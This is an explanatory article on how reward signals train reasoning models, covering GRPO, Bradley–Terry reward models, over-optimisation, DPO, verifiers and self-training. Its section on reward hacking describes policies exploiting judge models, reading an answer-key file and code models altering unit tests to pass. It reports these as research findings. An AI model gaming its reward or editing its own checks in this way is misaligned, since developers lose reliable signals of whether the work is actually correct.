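# Training reasoning models with labelled examples, rankings and weighted decision trees

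## How a reward signal trains a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same question asked twice will therefore usually get two different answers. In training, developers sample several answers to a question, score each one by how good it is, and adjust the model so that answers like the better ones become more probable. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from texts to imitate. According to Transformer's online article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use it to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models.

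The reward signal is a number, which a developer can produce in several ways. The developer can check the model's answer against a labelled example, which may be a question stored with its known answer, a demonstration, or a mark of right or wrong. The developer can also rank several answers to the same question, or break an answer into separate qualities and apply weighted criteria or a decision tree to them. The training procedure is much the same for all of these methods.

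### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the later stages of language-model training, describes the procedure as a cycle of sampling multiple answers to each question in a set, taking gradient steps towards the correct answers, and returning to the same questions. A gradient step is a small change to the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities, in the direction that most increases a chosen quantity. One pass achieves little, and Lambert reports that training may go over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times.

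*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures for one such run, in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions. The policy, meaning the model being trained, wrote 16 answers to each question, or 512 in all. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers. People cannot mark answers at that rate, so programs marked them. For mathematics questions, a program took the final answer from a fixed place in the text, compared it with a stored reference answer, and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

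A small example shows what happens to those ones and zeros. Suppose the policy is asked to explain to a child when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 2 h 35 min. The right answer is 17:15. The policy writes four answers, and a program marks them with an answer key, a list of questions with their known answers.

| Answer | Arrival time | Explanation | Reward from the answer key | Advantage |
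|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right (17:15) | clear | 1 | +1 |
| B | right (17:15) | terse | 1 | +1 |
| C | wrong | clear | 0 | −1 |
| D | wrong | terse | 0 | −1 |

The advantage in the last column is the quantity that training acts on. It expresses how far an answer's reward lies above or below the average for its group. The formula comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse of reasoning training. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

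$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their average. In the train example the average is 0.5 and every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Answers A and B get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and C and D get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. These values assume that one averages the squared deviations over all $G$ answers, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. *CorrGRPO* (2026) divides by one less than the number of answers, which would turn the advantages into ±0.87. The signs and the order stay the same.

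GRPO compares each answer with its group because a score of 1 alone doesn't show whether the answer is better than what the policy usually produces for that question. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computing that the second model would need.

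The last part of the step changes the probabilities. For each answer $o_i$ to question $q$, training considers the ratio between the answer's probability under the adjusted policy and its probability under the policy that wrote it:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

It then adjusts the parameters to increase the average of $\rho_i A_i$ over the group, which means making A and B, with their positive advantages, more probable and C and D less probable. A limit on the ratio keeps any one step from changing the policy too much. With a limit of 20 per cent, for instance, raising A's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value, or lowering C's below 0.8 times, does not increase the training objective any further. Many versions also penalise the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model, though *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that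 many implementations drop this penalty. The adjusted policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

When only the finished answer earns a reward, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in that answer the same advantage, whether or not the token belongs to a correct step. If A reaches 17:15 through a false step that a later mistake cancels out, training reinforces the false step. Training also discourages C's correct addition of the two hours if C goes wrong only over the minutes. Some of these training errors average out over many samples, because correct steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

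### What cancels within a group

Suppose a developer adds 10 to every reward in the train example, so that they become 11, 11, 10 and 10. The average also goes up by 10, each reward keeps its distance from the average, and the spread does not change. The advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number has no effect either. *MO-GRPO* (2025) sets out the algebra. With average $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$, a multiplier $a > 0$ and an added amount $b$,

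$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

DeepSeek's program added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Once all 16 answers to a question keep to the format, this reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out, unlike a bonus that only some of them earn. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports a related check, with the policy held fixed, in which shifting all the rewards in a group or multiplying them all by a positive number did not systematically change the update, while changes specific to single answers could.

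An advantage therefore measures an answer's quality only relative to the others in its group. Even if all four answers to a hard question are bad, some get positive advantages as long as their rewards differ. *RePO* (2025) points out that if the rewards are all the same, every advantage is zero and the answers are wasted. This is common when questions are far too easy or far too hard for the policy. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) A policy that answers the train question correctly all four times learns nothing more from the answer key, even if a child could not follow two of the explanations.

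Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences in reward. *ViRA* (2026) analyses the case in which all the answers in a group are correct and one receives a small extra penalty. For example, if one of four correct answers loses 0.01 for being slightly long, its advantage is −1.73 and the others get +0.58. The advantages would be exactly the same if it had lost 0.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with only two answers in a group, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, and its experiments omit the division. This hardly matters with a right-or-wrong reward, but it matters a good deal with any finely graded reward, because an accidental difference of 0.01 can push the policy as hard as a real one when nothing else separates the answers.

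### Judging the four answers in other ways

To judge the answers with a labelled example, a developer needs a stored copy of the correct arrival time and a verifier (a program or model that checks an answer for correctness). The verifier has to find the time in each answer and recognise that "quarter past five" means 17:15. The explanation doesn't affect the result, so A and B tie. A developer who also wanted to judge clarity would need further labels, such as an example explanation to imitate or someone's mark for each of the four answers. Some questions also have no answer to store. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence on known answers among the main limitations of automatic checkers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is difficult to determine.

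A ranking needs no stored time, but it does need a human or machine judge that can choose the better of two answers. Each comparison records the chosen and rejected answers, and four answers make six possible pairs. Most are easy to judge, such as the three in which A is clearly better. The hard pair is B, a correct answer that a child may not follow, against C, a pleasant explanation of the wrong time. To choose correctly, the judge has to do the sum and know that correctness matters more than charm here. A judge that skips the sum will probably choose C. Developers often train a reward model on many such comparisons so that it can predict preferences and score new answers. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Lambert notes in the book's chapter on reward models that adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the predicted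 preferences unchanged. The constant has no effect in GRPO either. However, neither the comparisons nor the training step can establish whether the best of the four answers is any good.

To use a weighted decision tree, the developer has to decide in advance what makes an answer good. A decision tree is a sequence of threshold questions about an answer's features that ends in a leaf, which holds a score or a probability. Here the features would be correctness and clarity. The answer key can measure correctness, but measuring clarity requires a readability formula or a judge model (a language model that scores answers). The developer also has to choose a threshold for "clear enough", an order for the questions, and a value for every leaf. The order and the values determine how much each feature matters. If the tree begins with correctness and sends every wrong answer to one low leaf, C gains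 nothing from its clear prose. Another tree might give C a little credit for clarity but keep it below B. Either tree can score A above B, which the answer key alone could not do. A weighted checklist uses the same features without the branching and adds up the weighted verdicts.

In work on reasoning models, "tree" can also mean a search tree, the branching set of partial solutions explored from one question. For the train question, one branch might add two hours to reach 16:40 and then add the 35 minutes. Another might add the minutes first, reach 15:15, and then add the hours. A third might write 16:75 and stop. Liu and colleagues describe systems in which a reward model scores points in the search tree, and the scores determine which branch to extend and which finished solution to keep. The nodes of a decision tree are instead questions about a finished answer. A developer could use both,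 with a search tree to produce answer A and a decision tree to grade it.

### Reward hacking and the grounds of comparison

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the developer meant it to measure. Suppose a judge model gives its highest scores to friendly, well-organised prose. C then outscores B, and training moves the policy towards fluent explanations of wrong times. The run looks successful on a chart of rewards because the reward keeps rising.

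Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They distinguish a proxy reward, which training optimises, from the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, an imperfect proxy can meet this condition only if one of the two rewards is constant, so no useful one is unhackable. The theorem shows only that a bad policy is possible, and how often training arrives at one is an empirical question.

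*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses a looser definition (an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward) and separates flaws in the reward from gaps in the training environment. The judge model that favors friendly prose is a flaw in the reward, so the developer has to change what earns points. If the policy can open files and finds the answer key in one of them, the reward may be reasonable, and the developer has to block access to that file. The boundary is unclear because the reward and the environment together define the task.

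Researchers differ on how far automatic checking protects against this. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. Lambert likewise considers models robust to over-optimisation on mathematics and code with checkable answers. Yet *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists code-writing models that altered the unit tests (small programs that check other programs) to pass them. Both observations can be true, because a policy that can edit its test file has much more room to cheat than one checked against a stored arrival time it cannot access.

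Labelled examples, rankings and decision trees can be compared by their resistance to gaming, the human labour and computing needed for each usable reward, the range of tasks they cover, and their legibility, meaning how easily a person can find out why an answer received its reward. Somebody writes down 17:15 once and the program can reuse it for as many samples as the run requires, while a reward model needs annotation, training, scoring and upkeep, as Liu and colleagues set out. An answer key can be used to check the arrival time but not whether a child would understand the answer. To find the reason for a reward, a person can look at the time stored in the answer key or follow the decision tree's path to the leaf. A reward model gives answer C a single number, and the reasons for it are somewhere in the model's parameters.

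## Ranking answers in pairs, from Bradley–Terry to reward models, 1952 to 2024

A reward model turns records such as "this answer beat that one" into a score for each answer. Most developers do this with a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Statisticians have used it to rate sports teams, and Elo chess ratings use the same idea, that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

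### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives every item a positive strength $p$. The chance of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is then $i$'s share of the two strengths combined:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item with strength 3 therefore beats an item with strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so Lambert follows the usual practice of writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ has no limits. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

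$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A to the train question (right and clear) a score of 2.0 and answer B (right but terse) a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 0.731. Training compares this prediction with the labeller's actual choice by means of a loss, a number that training tries to make small. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

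$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.313. The slope of the loss determines how much each label changes the scores. A label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.269, and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.731. These changes cancel out when 73.1 per cent of labellers choose A, so the gap settles at 1.0 if people disagree at that rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

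Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about labellers under which this curve is correct. They assume that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each labeller perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever answer then looks better. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Normally distributed biases give a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model of rewards.

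### What the scores leave open

Since only the gap enters the formula, scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would fit the labels for A and B as well as 2.0 and 1.0. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that the added constant can also differ between questions, so scores of 2.0 on the train question and 3.0 on a question about tides don't show that the answer about tides is better. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Doubling them makes the gap 2.0 and the predicted preference 0.881, which fits the labels worse if only 73 per cent of labellers chose A.

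A developer could set the constants relative to one another by having labellers compare answers to different questions. Sun and colleagues tried this with a simulated labeller and obtained better reward models. Most of the benefit came where two answers to the same question were too similar for a comparison to be informative, which they found is often the case when pairs are sampled randomly.

The 1952 model also assumed that each item takes part in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast a public arena that ranks chatbots with the data used to train reward models. The arena had collected 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. In reward-model training data, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so estimating a separate score for every answer is hopeless. The reward model instead computes the score from the text. Developers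 usually replace a language model's last layer with a small one that reads the model's internal representation at the end of the answer and outputs one number. The comparisons then train parameters that all answers share, so the model can score answers that nobody has compared.

Where a labeller ranks several answers, the Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, the best answer from all of them, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With $K$ answers numbered in order of preference,

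$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

For three answers with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. According to Lambert, Starling, an early family of openly available chat models, used a reward model of this kind.

### From behaviour clips to language models

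Reinforcement learning from human feedback took its modern form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the true reward. They focused on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they could not be compared. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the sum over a clip was its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy learned from these predicted rewards while people compared new clips.

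They corrected for human error by assuming that the labeller answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Under the plain formula, a wrong label on an obvious pair can produce an arbitrarily large loss. With the correction, no choice has a predicted probability below 5 per cent, so the loss from one label cannot exceed about 3.0.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Each judgement took three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

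Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons were a better training signal than scores. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward. The program either compared two clips or reported each clip's total reward, which the network learned to predict by regression. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, the two methods often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better. The experiment measured how useful each signal was to the network. Because the program made no mistakes, the experiment could not test whether people give comparisons more consistently than scores, which was the main reason Christiano and colleagues had preferred comparisons. Testing that would require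 matched experiments with human labellers.

Another variant collected comparisons only at the start of training. The policy's behaviour then changed in ways that the reward model's labelled data didn't cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons of the policy's current behaviour throughout training prevented this. Researchers returned to the idea in 2025 with tournaments among a policy's own sampled answers.

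Researchers next applied this approach to language models. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), Ziegler and colleagues were the first to do so, in 2019, when they asked people to choose from batches of four texts. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues switched to pairs and concentrated on summarization. Summaries suit comparison because no answer key can list every good summary of an article, but a reader can usually tell which of two is better.

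OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) extended the method to instructions of all kinds. Lambert reports that its labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt and that the reward model trained on every pair in the ranking. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so a ranking yields far more training data than a single comparison. But the pairs overlap heavily, and when OpenAI's researchers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and divided their total loss by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine answers did not count six times as much as one with four.

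### Over-optimization

A reward model only approximates the judgements of the people who labelled its data, and training a policy against it favours answers that it scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

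They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, leaving the policy's parameters unchanged. They measured how far each method moved from the original policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers.

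The proxy's score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The starting policy has a score of zero. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, quality would peak at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and by $d = 4$ the policy would be no better than before optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to $n$ = 60,000, which is a stricter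 test than fitting a curve to existing data.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. With a penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no higher gold score. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

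Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would favour both lucky noise and real quality, so real quality would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy score. A decline requires a different kind of noise or errors that optimisation can exploit systematically. The experiment's numbers apply to real human judgements only to a limited extent, because its "human" is a single model whose judgements are always consistent.

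Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

They treat the answers' true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve. A policy that stays close to its starting point can favour good answers only to a limited degree, which gives the limit in $K$. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the others, so the policy cannot do better than pick the best of those $2M$. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula accounted for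 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. If it holds generally, increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12 per cent. The formula also implies that a developer should increase the distance the policy may move from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Removing the separate reward model

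In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling during training. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the DPO loss, whose derivation takes three steps.

The starting point is the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (This $\beta$ is a weight that the developer chooses and has nothing to do with the one in the curves above.) That goal has an exact solution:

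$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer $y$ to question $x$ by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives

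$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The troublesome last term depends on the question alone. It is therefore the same for the chosen and the rejected answer, and it cancels when one puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

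The method works because Bradley–Terry probabilities don't change when the same constant is added to the score of every answer to a question. The policy acts as its own reward model, and an answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a gap of 1.0 between A and B requires the odds of A against B to rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 200-token answer needs an increase of only about 5 per cent per token.

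DPO also suffers from over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when the gold score is replaced by the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting the objective for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

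### Three disputed assumptions

Bradley–Terry scores all answers on one scale shared by everyone. The derivation by Sun and colleagues treats disagreement between labellers as random bias around a shared true value. Suppose 60 per cent of children always prefer a short explanation of the train times and 40 per cent always prefer a long one. The model scores the short explanation 0.41 higher, exactly as it would if every child chose it 60 per cent of the time. A policy that maximises the score will write short explanations for everyone. Lambert and colleagues trace the difficulty to the history of reinforcement learning, whose methods come from control problems with a clear and stable measure of success. They argue that this foundation conflicts with reducing many people's desires to one function, and that preferences also drift over time.

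The model also rules out cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, matching each preference would require a score gap of 0.85 in its direction, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Sun and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues (2023) with this objection and with the point that the policy with the highest Bradley–Terry score may not be the one whose answers people most often prefer. Rankings like those for InstructGPT can hide the problem, because the pairs from a single ranked list are always consistent with each other.

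Finally, a comparison doesn't record how strong the preference was. If a labeller barely prefers A to B but strongly prefers A to D, the two records look the same. Bradley–Terry recovers strength only indirectly, by assuming that people disagree more often about close pairs. If every labeller prefers A to B, even slightly, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap is best. Gao and colleagues had this problem in their experiment, where the gold model's labels were never ambiguous, and had to rescale the proxies' scores afterwards. The effect is worse for DPO, because widening the gap means changing the policy itself. Azar and colleagues (2023) warn that DPO can then overfit badly.

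### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues reply that a reward model can pick the best answer without accurate probabilities, as long as its scores put answers in the same order as their true values. Any method that preserves this order will work, and Bradley–Terry is one of several. As an alternative, they label every chosen answer a win and every rejected answer a loss, ignore which answers were paired, and train an ordinary classifier to predict wins. They use the classifier's confidence as the score.

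The experiments compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two data sets and existing reward models as simulated labellers. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38 per cent. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. All of these tests used the best of 500 sampled answers, because running PPO for every setting would have taken too much computation.

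Picking the best of 500 depends only on order, so the tests could not have revealed a case in which order is insufficient. Training with GRPO provides one. Suppose two reward models both put the four answers to the train question in the correct order:

| Answer | Score, model 1 | Advantage | Score, model 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, clear) | 10 | +1.10 | 10 | +1.70 |
| B (right, terse) | 9 | +0.88 | 2 | −0.32 |
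| C (wrong, clear) | 1 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.57 |
| D (wrong, terse) | 0 | −1.10 | 0 | −0.82 |

Both models order all six pairs correctly, but training with the first makes B more probable and training with the second makes it less probable, because the second scores B below the group's average. The order of single answers also does not determine the order of policies. A policy that always writes B scores higher than one that writes A and C equally often under the first model (9 against 5.5), but lower under the second (2 against 5.5).

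The reply is right about unlimited optimisation, which ends with the policy writing only the highest-scoring answer. Developers stop well short of that, and if they include a KL penalty, the exact solution above makes each answer's probability depend on the size of its reward. Christiano and colleagues had already observed that the relative size of rewards matters for learning in their robotics tasks. Getting the order right is also difficult in practice, because a reward model would have to rank correctly all the answers that the policy might come to write. Gao and colleagues' curves turn downward because the proxies stop ranking answers correctly as the policy moves away from the answers in their training data.

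### Adding the strength of preference

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) accounted for strength of preference by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the loss. In Lambert's example, a chosen answer rated 5 out of 5 and a rejected one rated 2 give a margin of 3. For a score gap of 1.0, this margin raises the loss from 0.313 to 2.127, which trains the reward model to separate the two answers further. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

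Two people who agree on which answer is better may still rate it differently, so ratings bring back the problem that comparisons were meant to avoid. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask the labeller to compare two preferences and say which is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then A's lead over B should be at least as large as C's lead over D, so training uses C's lead as the margin for A's. Training holds C's lead fixed during the update, because it could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the preference for C over D.

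They tested this as an extension of DPO on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They derived the strength labels from the numerical scores that the data included for each answer. One version used every preference equally often as the stronger of a pair. Another paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the pair. A larger reward model judged the trained policies' answers.

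| Training method | Held-out pairs in the right order | Win rate over ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| DPO with margins taken from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Strength labels, each preference used equally | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Strength labels, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Chittepu and colleagues found that the version that ordered the most pairs correctly wrote worse answers than a version whose accuracy was nine percentage points lower. The more accurate version had gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost some on strong ones. This is further evidence that the share of correctly ordered pairs is not a sufficient measure of a reward signal, although here the scores came from the policy itself rather than a separate reward model.

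In this table, strength labels outperform margins from the scores, but the difference is within the margin of error. The difference was larger, at 62.2 against 56.9 per cent, when GPT-4.1-mini supplied the strength labels for 5,000 preferences. The judge was trained on the same collection of data as the policies, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69 per cent of the time. Neither experiment used strength labels from people, so the claim that people find such judgements easier than ratings still relies on earlier research into other kinds of comparison.

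## Labelled answers and labelled steps, 2021 to 2026

Unlike summaries and chat replies, many mathematics problems have a final answer that a program can check. In 2021 and 2022 researchers used such problems to train reasoning in three ways. They trained models to imitate worked solutions, trained verifiers on solutions marked right or wrong, and trained models on their own solutions that had reached the known answer.

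### Imitation and trained verifiers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. People wrote each problem and a worked solution with two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, adjusts a model to make each token of the human solution more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. After this training, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems. When it was trained instead to write the final answer without any steps, it solved 5.2 per cent.

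Models trained to imitate solutions improved slowly as they grew larger. Extrapolating from their results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80 per cent of the problems. Training longer on the same solutions made the model's answers less varied. Its single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right fell sharply.

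They therefore trained a second model, a verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They first fine-tuned a generator on the human solutions, stopping after two passes to keep its answers varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and a program marked each one by its final answer. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without any further human work. They trained the verifier on these. At test time, it scored 100 new solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest score.

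A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI reported that its system scored 55 per cent on a sample of the problems, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 per cent on the same sample.

The verifier makes a prediction after every token, and the training target for each prediction is the mark of the whole solution, 1 or 0. The loss is the squared error, which is smallest when the prediction equals the average target. If three quarters of the solutions that begin with a given line end correctly, the best prediction after that line is 0.75. The verifier therefore learns to estimate the value of a partial solution, even though its labels are only for final answers. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier trained to predict only at the end of each solution learned faster at first but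 soon overfitted.

Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these predictions also have a fixed meaning. A verifier that predicts 0.1 for each of the four answers to the train question rates each one as probably wrong.

The verifier had weaknesses that recur in later work. Its choices improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400 and then got worse, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it rates highly. Gao and colleagues later measured the same kind of decline with reward models. A small verifier worked well with a large generator. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse clues instead of checking the reasoning. The program checked only final answers, so it marked some solutions with faulty reasoning as correct.

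### Training on a model's own correct solutions

Worked solutions are expensive to write. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with about ten of them and a large set of questions with known answers. They showed the examples to GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and had it write its reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the solutions that reached the known answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model until it stopped improving.

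Questions the model never solves contribute nothing to this loop. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and had the model write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training data, so the model was trained as if it had found the solution unaided.

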